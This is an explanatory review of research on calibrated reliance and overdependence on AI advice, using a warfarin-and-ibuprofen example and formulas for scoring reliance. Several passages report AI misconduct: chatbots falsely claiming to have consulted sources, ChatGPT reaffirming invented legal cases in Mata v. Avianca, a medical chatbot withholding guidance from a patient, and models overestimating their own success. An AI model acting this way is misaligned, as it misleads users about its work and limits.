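# Calibrated reliance and overdependence on AI systems: evidence on designs that avoid exaggerated claims

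## Reliance, overdependence and exaggerated claims: what the terms mean

People who take advice from an AI system can follow it too much or too little. Researchers first studied this problem with machines in cockpits and factories, and it now also arises when people use chatbots in everyday life. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Much current research is about whether people rely on such systems better when the systems state their limits and their makers do not exaggerate the systems' abilities.

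Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The right answer is no, unless her doctor has agreed, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The chatbot may give her that answer or the opposite one, and she has to decide whether to rely on it.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that someone is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior. A woman who asks a chatbot about a pill relies on the answer if it leads her to take the pill or leave it in the packet. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and operators who rely on one because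 they doubt themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies by Raees and Papangelis (2026), notes that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. The woman may be in that position if the pharmacy is closed, and a questionnaire about her trust would then be a poor guide to whether she takes the pill.

Dependence is a pattern over months or years. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about ibuprofen is not dependent on it, but she is if, a year later, she no longer reads the leaflet or rings the pharmacist and cannot settle any question about medicines without the chatbot. Overdependence is a lasting pattern of this kind that leaves a person less able or less willing to judge or act alone, in a way she would not endorse on reflection. It can develop even when every answer is correct, which is the main reason to distinguish it from overreliance,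 a fault in particular decisions.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently, so two studies that both report "overreliance" may have measured quite different things. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on loss of skill and addiction, uses "over-reliance" to mean handing tasks to AI at the expense of one's own abilities, which is closer to overdependence. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two terms. They count use as overdependence when it is more frequent than necessary and replaces a person's own judgment and learning.

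### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, so there are four possible cases for the woman with the sore back.

| | She follows the advice | She does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right ("do not combine them") | Correct reliance: she avoids the risk of bleeding | Underreliance: she takes ibuprofen anyway |
| The advice is wrong ("they are safe together") | Overreliance: she takes both drugs | Correct self-reliance: she doubts the answer and leaves the ibuprofen alone |

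Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegating a decision when delegation is undesirable as overreliance, a form the table leaves out. If the woman let the chatbot decide whether she should stop warfarin altogether, that would be overreliance even if the answer were right, because the decision needs a blood test and someone who knows her history.

Calibrated reliance, which most papers call "appropriate reliance", means following the system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. It requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well without showing any discrimination. For example, if a chatbot correctly answers 95 out of 100 drug questions, someone who always follows it makes five errors of overreliance and none of underreliance.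 Always following the chatbot may still be sensible for a person who knows no pharmacology. Researchers have proposed several competing formulas for scoring such cases.

Automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's recommendation without checking it independently, is one cause of overreliance. The bias is just as strong when the machine is right, but it then goes unnoticed.

### From autopilots to chatbots

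The terms go back to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use meant that operators voluntarily switched automation on or off. Misuse meant relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse meant neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. Designers set alarms without considering how rare the danger was, so the alarms kept going off for nothing and operators began to ignore them. Abuse meant that designers and managers automated a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which could lead operators to misuse or disuse the automation. Many later studies omit abuse, which is a pity because the category places part of the blame for a user's bad decision on whoever built and deployed the system.

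Lee and See explained misuse and disuse by a mismatch between trust and capability. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They called a good match between trust and capability "calibration". (In work on language models, the word usually means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers a system gives at 80% confidence are right.) They said trust should also change when capability changes, which they called resolution, and attach to particular functions and moments, which they called specificity. The woman might reasonably trust a chatbot about two common drugs but trust it much less about a new herbal supplement. They advised engineers to "design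 for appropriate trust not greater trust".

Experiments on AI advice multiplied around 2020, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe the typical set-up, in which a model predicts a label and a person accepts or rejects it. This set-up suits chatbots poorly. A chatbot's answer may be right about ibuprofen but give the wrong safe dose for the painkiller it suggests instead, and a user could follow one part of the answer and not the other. Users may also assume that a chatbot is equally competent in warfarin, divorce and Python because it responds fluently on all three.

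### Four sorts of capability claim

How the woman interprets the answer depends on what she believes about the chatbot, and some of those beliefs come from the chatbot's own text and from its maker. A capability claim is anything that tells a user what a system knows, can do or has done. An overclaim is a capability claim stronger than the system's performance supports.

Every answer expresses some degree of confidence. "Yes, that is safe" expresses more than "that is probably safe", and a percentage would make it explicit. Checking whether that confidence is justified requires comparing confidence with accuracy across many answers. The wording needs a separate check, because users see the wording and not the probability behind it. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on how training shapes the way models talk, argues that a model can be statistically calibrated but still overconfident in its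 wording, because the people who rate answers during training do not consistently reward expressions of doubt.

A chatbot can also describe its abilities ("I can check all your medicines against each other"), and a tester can check this by giving it the task. It can also report work it has supposedly done, such as "I looked this up in the current prescribing information." Whether this is true doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. A log of the system's actions would show whether it did the work, but the woman doesn't have one. A false report of this kind may do more damage than a confident tone, because it gives her a reason not to look up the information herself.

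If the maker describes a product in the app store as "a pharmacist in your pocket", a user may form a belief about it before her first conversation. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that such framing changes the mental capacities people attribute to a model, but that its effects on reliance were "nuanced". A grander description therefore does not necessarily lead to more reliance.

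Disclaimers are also claims about what an AI system can do. The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" isn't exaggerated, but it applies equally to good and bad answers, so it can't help a user tell them apart.

### Stating limits and being right

The epistemic boundary separates what a system has grounds to assert from what it does not. For a current chatbot, the combination of warfarin and ibuprofen lies well inside the boundary, because doctors have written about it for decades. Warfarin with the herbal mixture her sister sent may lie outside. The state of her kidneys is also outside, because the chatbot has no record of it, but uploading a blood test would move the boundary. *Learning from AVA* (2026), a paper on an AI research assistant for development policy, lists the usual ways of marking the boundary: signals of uncertainty, sources the user can inspect, and abstention, which means declining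 to answer because the grounds are too weak.

Accuracy scores do not show whether a system claims more than it knows. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) explains that standard benchmarks give no credit for either an invented answer or an honest "I don't know", so a model that fabricates and a model that declines can get the same score, even though they would pose very different risks to users.

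*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) defines epistemic humility as the capacity to make the limits of a system's reliability visible when a person is deciding whether to rely on it. An accurate system can lack this humility by overstating its certainty, while a system that is wrong can still show it by flagging its output as unverified. For example, telling the woman "Nobody may ever take both" would give her the right guidance but claim too much, since some patients do take both under supervision. Telling her "I think it is fine, but I could not confirm this, so ask a pharmacist before you take any" would be wrong, but would probably do her no harm if she asked a pharmacist first.

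Karnatak and colleagues say a warning should tell the user what to do next as well as express uncertainty, and the system should maintain it when the user asks "are you sure?". In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed precedents that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it reaffirmed that they were.

Humility is one of three conditions in their framework, and a system that lacks one cannot make up for it with more of another. Epistemic access means that a user can in practice inspect the basis of an answer and contest it. Resistance to epistemic injustice means that a system does not discount what people know or need because of who they are. One of their examples, a test of medical chatbots, is close to the woman's situation. A psychiatrist received detailed guidance on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same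 clinical problem received a generic referral. The referral looks like abstention, but the model evidently had the information, and the patient could not tell whether it lacked the information or withheld it. Karnatak and colleagues say the framework is a norm, not a validated measure, so their cases illustrate it but do not test it.

Accuracy still matters. A chatbot that flagged every answer as doubtful would avoid exaggerated claims but be useless. However, Lee and See argue that the best-performing automation may be too complex for its users to understand, and that a simpler, less capable machine that they can judge may sometimes serve them better.

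### When dependence is a problem

The woman depended on her pharmacist before she had a chatbot, and nobody thought that was a problem. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of the training process. *Claude's Constitution* gives a usable test for distinguishing acceptable reliance from the harmful kind: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection."

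A bookkeeper who wants a script that merges forty spreadsheets and a student who wants to learn to program might type the same request into an AI system and get the same working code. The bookkeeper would endorse this reliance because he never wanted to write code and loses nothing he values. The student, however, misses the practice she came for. Askell and Carlsmith make the same distinction between a person who has said that she wants to improve her own abilities and one who just wants the code.

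The test is harder to apply than these two cases suggest. A chatbot sees the user's request but often not the goal behind it. Goals also change, and the bookkeeper may want a job next year that involves programming. Users also need to know how relying on AI affects them. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report cites a study in which clinicians detected tumours during colonoscopy less often after several months of working with AI assistance. Doctors who haven't noticed such a decline can't take it into account when they judge their own reliance.

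Questionnaires may not measure what the test is meant to identify either. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent did not, as a group, score as dependent on existing scales, many of which derive from clinical work on addiction. Respondents described dependence as constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing over tasks, and they spoke of abilities wasting away. Their own label is also an imperfect guide, because a person can call herself dependent on a chatbot without regretting it, as she might with her glasses.

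Researchers also disagree about how much a user must be able to check. Askell and Carlsmith accept dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopedia even when people cannot easily verify what they learn, provided the source is reliable and their trust would change if it were not. Karnatak and colleagues want the user to have adequate grounds for relying on the particular answer, and practical means of inspecting it. Askell and Carlsmith's looser standard allows the woman to trust a chatbot with a good record on drug interactions, while the stricter one also requires that she see where this answer came from. The looser standard seems closer to how people live with experts, but it depends on licences, reputations and published error rates, and little of this exists yet for chatbots.

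### From honest claims to better reliance

Most designs in this field are based on the hypothesis that honest claims about a system's capabilities give people accurate beliefs about it, and that accurate beliefs lead them to rely on it better. This resembles the sequence that Lee and See took from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

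A system designed to report its confidence honestly may still report it inaccurately, so that its stated confidence does not track whether its answers are right. Karnatak and colleagues use the term "misinformed deference" for cases where a user pays careful attention to that confidence and is misled by it.

An accurate claim may still not give users an accurate belief. *Learning from AVA* cites studies in which users misread numerical confidence or ignored it. Users can also misread abstentions. Karnatak and colleagues report that when the AVA assistant had only about 50 reports to draw on, it declined 40 to 70% of questions, and users took the refusals as a sign of a weak system. After the collection grew to over 4,000 reports, abstentions fell below 10% and users could read them as judgments about the evidence. The whole product had also improved by then, so it is unclear what changed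 users' minds.

Zhou and colleagues tested part of the chain in an experiment with 500 people. Some saw only a generic disclaimer. Others read cards on the risks of using chatbots, in general or for health, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust moderately (by 0.45 standard deviations) but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The study measured attitudes but not decisions. Lower trust across the board would make the woman more willing to dismiss a wrong reassurance and, to the same degree, a correct warning.

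People do not always act on their beliefs. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* separates three errors: a person may not realise that she has an alternative, may misjudge which option is better, or may knowingly choose the worse one. Honest claims address the misjudgment, but they do little for a woman who knows that she ought to ring an out-of-hours pharmacist and takes the pill anyway because her back hurts. Some designers therefore try to change behaviour directly through cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first.

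Even if every link in the chain held, the result would be better single decisions, which would not necessarily reduce overdependence. Honesty might increase it. A chatbot that is usually right and says when it is unsure gives the woman good reason to come back, and each time she gets a good answer from it, she skips the leaflet again.

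## When following AI advice is the right choice, and how reliance is measured

Accepting the chatbot's answer without checking the leaflet may be sensible for the woman, depending on how often the chatbot is wrong, how bad a wrong answer would be for her and how much trouble it is to check. Anyone who scores her reliance as good or bad also makes assumptions about all three, often without stating them.

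### Whom to follow and when to check

When people can't check a chatbot's answer and it differs from their own opinion, they should follow whichever is more likely to be right in that case. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this strategy-graded reliance, because they judge the decision by what the person could expect beforehand, not by how it turned out. They give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it when they see snow. A photographer who knew only the camera's average accuracy would have to either always accept its setting or never accept it.

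Following the likelier answer is a good rule only if both mistakes are about equally bad. If the woman wrongly takes ibuprofen with her warfarin, she may bleed, whereas wrongly going without it means a night of back pain. If she would pay £2,000 to avoid the bleeding and £20 to avoid the pain, she should take the pill only if the chance that the combination is unsafe is below about 1% (20 ÷ 2,020). A chatbot's 95% confidence that the combination is safe is therefore not enough reason to take the pill.

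Usually she can check, and a check is worth making when

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check.

Suppose the chatbot gets 5% of such questions wrong, a wrong answer would cost her £2,000, and the leaflet would reveal four out of five errors. Reading it is worth 0.05 × £2,000 × 0.8 = £80, so she should read it if that takes five minutes and her time for those minutes is worth £2. If she had asked whether to take vitamin D with breakfast, a wrong answer might cost her only £5. By the same calculation, reading the leaflet would be worth 20p, which is less than her time, so she should skip it.

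People and machines can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a study in which language models make the decisions, includes 74 scenarios, and in 32 of them the best choice is not to check. In one, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a source, but the test would reduce its expected loss by only 0.046. Six of seven models chose to test anyway. Gemini, one of the six, saw the source pass and made the best possible choices from then on, so anyone looking only at its good result would miss its poor decision to check.

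Designers can change how much effort it takes to check AI advice more easily than they can change the stakes. Fok and Weld compare checking advice to checking a path through a maze. Finding a path takes a long search, but anyone can follow one that the AI has drawn and see whether it hits a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that people shown highlighted explanations overrelied less than people given written ones, as the rule would predict.

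Catching an error is worth less if putting it right takes work or may fail. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In their model, the net value of a check is

(1 − *a*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *w* − *c*] × *d* − *k*.

Here *a* is the chance that the AI is right and *w* the chance that the worker is. The worker gains *b* from success and loses *l* from failure, and redoing the task costs *c*. The check detects an error with probability *d* and costs *k*. In their example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. If redoing the task costs 2.5, catching an error is worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. A check that catches half the errors is worth 0.35 × 8 × 0.5 = 1.4, minus its cost *k*.

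A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors gains nothing by checking its answers, but with these numbers she is still better off handing over the task. Doing so lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%, so she loses 1.4 on average, but she saves 2.5 in effort. Her employer has 26 at stake on each result and bears only 30% of the burden of her effort, so the employer loses 2.6 on average and saves 0.75. The worker in this model is neither biased nor misinformed. Whether she relies too much on the AI depends on whose losses are counted, and many experiments count only right and wrong answers.

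Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in checking skill can lead one worker to delegate every task and another to delegate none. A worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best to delegate all of them or none.

### Two sources of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance by treating a person as choosing between her own first answer and the AI's. Her reliance level is the probability that she picks the AI's answer when the two differ. They exclude cases of agreement because either choice then gives the same result.

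One way to measure reliance is to compare the person's score with two reference points. The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever is better overall, the person or the AI, without looking at the individual case. The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff in each case. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person and the AI can add. The appropriate reliance level is the rate at which the ideal decision-maker follows the AI.

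For example, suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 80 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 ordinary questions but only 6 of the 20 unusual ones, and the person can see which are unusual. If she always followed the AI, she would get 60 right, which is the baseline. If she followed it on the ordinary questions and trusted herself on the unusual ones, she would get 54 + 14 = 68 right, which is the benchmark. She actually follows the AI on 57 questions and gets 53 right, 15 fewer than the benchmark.

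To explain the shortfall, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she too had to follow the AI exactly 57 times. She would have to reject its answer on three ordinary questions and would get 65.6 right on average. The difference from 68, which is 2.4 answers, is the reliance loss: the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other 12.6 answers are the discrimination loss, the cost of following it on the wrong questions. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 8, which gives losses of 0.30 and 1.58. A total above 1 means that she did worse than the baseline.)

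The split helps diagnose a problem but does not show how to fix it. If this person followed the AI on all 80 questions, her discrimination loss would fall to zero and her reliance loss would rise to 8 answers, but she would still get seven more right than she does now. Guo and colleagues say that an intervention aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

A reanalysis of three earlier experiments included one in which Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system. The AI alone did better than people using it in almost every condition, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding a human-AI team that outperforms both the person and the AI alone.

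Bansal and colleagues used questions from the American law-school admission test and an AI system about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

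These estimates can overstate how much discrimination loss people could avoid. Every hotel review is different, so if the researchers treat their data as covering every possible case, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows each answer in advance, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues used this upper bound for their main results and report that a more cautious version, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. The framework also can't show whether a person misjudged the AI or their own ability, and it doesn't cover chatbot users who accept only part of an answer.

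### Calibrated but no help

A person who wants to reduce her discrimination loss needs some sign of which answers to doubt. An AI system's stated confidence could provide one, but even calibrated confidence may not. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, reports 80% confidence each time and is right on 80. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for the 20 wrong answers as for the 80 right ones. Unless the user has other grounds for doubting particular answers, she can only compare 80% with her own chance of being right and follow the system always or never.

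Another system might also be right on 80 of 100 questions but say "95%" on 80 of them, where it is right 76 times, and "20%" on the other 20, where it is right 4 times. It is calibrated too, but its confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers. A user who follows it on the 80 and answers the other 20 herself, with 60% accuracy, gets 76 + 12 = 88 right. If she instead looks up those 20 answers, she finds 16 of the system's 20 errors. With the system that always says "80%", checking 20 answers would find about four errors.

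Confidence scores can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. If the system showed "99%" for answers that were right 95% of the time and "90%" for answers that were right 20% of the time, it would rank them as well as before. An engineer could correct the labels, but until then, a new user who trusted the "90%" label would accept 16 wrong answers out of every 20 with that label.

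### The usual measures

Most experiments use simpler scores than Guo and colleagues do. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again, a procedure borrowed from older research on advice from people.

Suppose the person in the example answered 200 questions. She and the AI agreed from the start on 120, and both were wrong on 10 of those. On the 80 disagreements, she did the following:

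| | AI right, her first answer wrong (60) | AI wrong, her first answer right (20) |
|---|---|---|
| She switches to the AI's answer | 45 | 12 |
| She keeps her own | 15 | 8 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out the common formulas for measuring reliance. "Relative AI reliance" (RAIR) and "relative self-reliance" (RSR) come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

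| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 177/200 = 0.885 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 57/80 = 0.71 |
| RAIR | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice right | 45/60 = 0.75 |
| RSR | Refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where her first answer was right and the advice wrong | 8/20 = 0.40 |
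| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers ÷ initial disagreements | 53/80 = 0.66 |

The agreement fraction mostly reflects coincidence, since someone who never looked at the advice would score 120/200, or 0.60. The switch fraction removes the coincidences but treats switches to right and wrong answers alike. RAIR and RSR count them separately, which is why Schemmer and colleagues insist that people answer once before seeing the advice. They also give an ethical reason for this requirement, because it matters whether the advice led a person to abandon the right answer or she would have been wrong anyway.

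For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

If someone guesses that a journey will take 10 hours, the chatbot says 14 and she settles on 13, the weight of advice is 3/4. It is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. The formula has no value when her first guess already equals the advice, and it does not indicate whether the advice was any good. (The appendix of the review by Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down.)

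RAIR and RSR are best read together because a design can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations led to a higher RAIR than feature-based ones, but a lower RSR than no explanation. People seem to have become more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

A single combined score for reliance can rise even when people don't get better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the higher score to mean that people were better able to tell right advice from wrong.

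A high RSR is easy to misread on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. Without explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR 30%, so people switched in 28% of the cases where the AI would mislead them and in 30% of the cases where it would correct them. They seem to have been reluctant to switch, almost regardless of whether the advice was right, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the switching rates were 31% and 39%, which suggests that people could distinguish right from wrong advice to some extent, though the rise in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05).

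The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different questions, but it suggests a simple test. If someone switches answers at random, their RAIR and RSR add up to about 1. The person in the worked example reaches 1.15, so she is slightly better than chance at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

Both ratios also need many cases. He and colleagues gave participants batches of six questions, with wrong advice on two. One person's RSR for a batch can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is undefined if her first answers to those two questions were both wrong. Averages over hundreds of people are steadier, but a single person's score is a weak measure of her reliance.

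### Is telling right from wrong the right standard?

The person in the example got 53 of the 80 disagreements right. If she had accepted all of the AI's advice, right or wrong, her RAIR would have been 1 and her RSR 0, but she would have got 60 right.

A little algebra shows when this happens. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and suppose that one of the two is always right. Her accuracy is then *q* × RAIR + (1 − *q*) × RSR, and blind following scores *q*. She does better than blind following only if

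RSR ÷ (1 − RAIR) > *q* ÷ (1 − *q*).

In the example, the left side is 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6 and the right side is 3. If the AI were right in 95% of disagreements, the right side would be 19. Even a person who refused every piece of wrong advice would then have to accept about 95% of the right advice to match the AI's accuracy. As AI systems become more accurate than their users, most people soon lack the skill to improve on them by second-guessing.

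One objection to defining good reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice is that nobody can apply the definition until the result is known. Fok and Weld call such a definition outcome-graded. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which the AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this definition following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no one could have told the cases apart beforehand. They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, following the AI is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

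A person can also score well under the outcome-graded definition and still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld describe Avery and Blake, who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers they can verify perfectly. Both accept the AI's correct answers and otherwise use their own judgment. This raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%, so their results differ by 27 points even though they rely on the AI equally well.

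Schemmer and colleagues use a different standard, under which reliance is appropriate when a person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Their own participants did not meet it. The standard is an attractive goal for a team, but it seems too strict as a definition of appropriate conduct. If an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, Schemmer and colleagues accept that a person should always follow the AI when it is better on average than she is. Her performance would then only match the AI's, so the best available policy would fail the test.

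Discriminating between good and bad advice is still useful, because the case for blind following depends on the AI continuing to be right as often as before. Suppose the person in the example moves to a subject where the AI is right in only 30 of 80 disagreements. She would get 30 right by following blindly, but about 42 if her RAIR and RSR stayed the same. Some of that advantage comes from following less often, but a person who follows everything has no protection when a system gets worse or is given an unfamiliar kind of question.

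Organisations also have people supervise AI decisions to catch mistakes. A supervisor with an RSR of zero catches none of the mistakes she could have caught, however good the average result. Fok and Weld doubt that someone who has learned to trust an AI blindly provides any meaningful oversight. Ibrahim and colleagues add that oversight gets harder as systems improve, because errors become rarer but outputs become more convincing, so the remaining errors are harder to spot. They note that the legal and social reasons for human oversight remain.

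The better standard for an individual decision, which Guo and colleagues formalise, is what a sensible person would have done with the information available. If the user had no way to tell the AI's errors from its right answers, following it every time was the appropriate choice, and the fault lies with the system or with whoever gave the user so little information. Discrimination, the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, should be scored separately. It shows how much protection the user would have if the AI's accuracy fell, and designers can improve it by giving users better signs of which answers to doubt.

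A more accurate chatbot may change whether the woman with the leaflet should read it. If the chatbot's error rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, reading the leaflet would be worth 0.001 × £2,000 × 0.8 = £1.60, less than the £2 it costs her, and she would be right to stop. The leaflet would be worth even less if the remaining errors were also harder to catch. But reporting an error may protect other users, and she has no reason to count that benefit when she decides whether to check. Someone other than her may therefore have to do the checking or pay for it.

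### Inconsistent use

Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, ten measured whether people's final answers were correct, regardless of their first answers. Another ten used RAIR and RSR or similar measures. The other two measured whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful, an approach its proponents call technology dominance.

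These approaches classify the same event differently. When a person is wrong at first and then takes correct advice, this is "appropriate reliance" in the approach based on final answers, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance approach. When the person and the AI are both wrong and the person keeps her answer, it counts as overreliance in studies based on final answers, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it.

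The overreliance rate also depends on which cases are counted. In the worked example, the person gave up 12 right answers to follow wrong AI advice. The review's appendix divides those 12 by all 80 initial disagreements, which gives a rate of 15%. RSR divides them by the 20 cases where she was right and the advice was wrong, which gives 60%. A third method counts all the wrong advice she ended up agreeing with, including the 10 errors she and the AI shared from the start, which gives 22/30, or 73%. All three are defensible, so a rate of 15% in one paper and 73% in another may describe identical behaviour.

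Accuracy, which can't distinguish overreliance from underreliance, was the most common measure in the review, reported by 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance as such, so the field has paid more attention to people who follow AI advice too much than to those who follow it too little. Ten studies reported RAIR and nine reported RSR, so at least one reported RAIR alone, even though a person who always follows the AI gets a perfect RAIR score.

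The experiments also share features that limit what we can learn from the scores. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one. Raees and Papangelis say that generative AI may need different measures, since its tasks often have no single correct answer.

### What the scores leave out

Twenty of the studies asked for a first answer, because researchers cannot calculate switching, RAIR or RSR without one. But asking people to answer before they see the advice is also a form of cognitive forcing, so it can change the behaviour being measured. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues had asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction at once and others made their own first, and the original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo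 and colleagues found that those who answered first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

Scores from such experiments may therefore overstate how appropriately people rely on AI in ordinary use. Few people write down an answer before they ask a chatbot, and many ask because they have none. If a researcher makes the woman guess whether warfarin and ibuprofen can be taken together, she forms a first answer that she would not have had at home.

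Chatbots make reliance harder to measure because a conversation may contain no single moment of decision. A chatbot can influence how someone frames a problem several turns before they decide anything. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the chatbot's text survives in the user's final draft and how its influence grows from turn to turn. They also suggest recording whether users open the sources, planting errors to see whether users notice them, and asking days or weeks later whether the advice worked out. For personal advice, where there may be no right answer to compare with, they would judge reliance by whether the user reached their goal. This measure can mislead, because a user can follow good advice and still fail, or succeed despite following bad advice.

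Questionnaires can't replace measuring what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on an AI system with their behaviour. Those who reported more reliance did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Self-reported reliance was more weakly correlated with how often people used the AI's explanations (r = 0.26). People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. A design that lowers reported trust may therefore leave most decisions unchanged.

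A score from one session also cannot reveal overdependence. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure isolated interactions and that few follow reliance over time. Repeating the same test a year later might not reveal it either, because RSR counts only cases in which the person's first answer was right. In the worked example, the AI gave wrong advice 30 times. The person knew the right answer in 20 of those cases and kept it in 8, so she ended up wrong 22 times. Suppose that after a year of heavy use she knows the right answer in only 5 of 30 such cases and keeps it in 2. Her RSR is still 0.40, but she is now wrong 28 times. To detect the change, researchers have to test her without the AI before and after the year of use.

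## Tests of AI systems: do they know and state their limits?

An AI system can warn users about a doubtful answer only if it can identify which answers are doubtful and express that doubt in its wording. Researchers can test both abilities without users. They ask a model to predict how well it will do on a task and compare the prediction with the result, or they check whether its expressions of doubt match its errors. Such tests can cover thousands of questions, but they don't measure how users respond. For example, a chatbot might accurately express its uncertainty about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, but a user with a sore back might read only the first line and miss the warning.

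### Forecasting success

A model's claim that it can fix a bug is a prediction that testers can check. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still gave higher confidence, on average, to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

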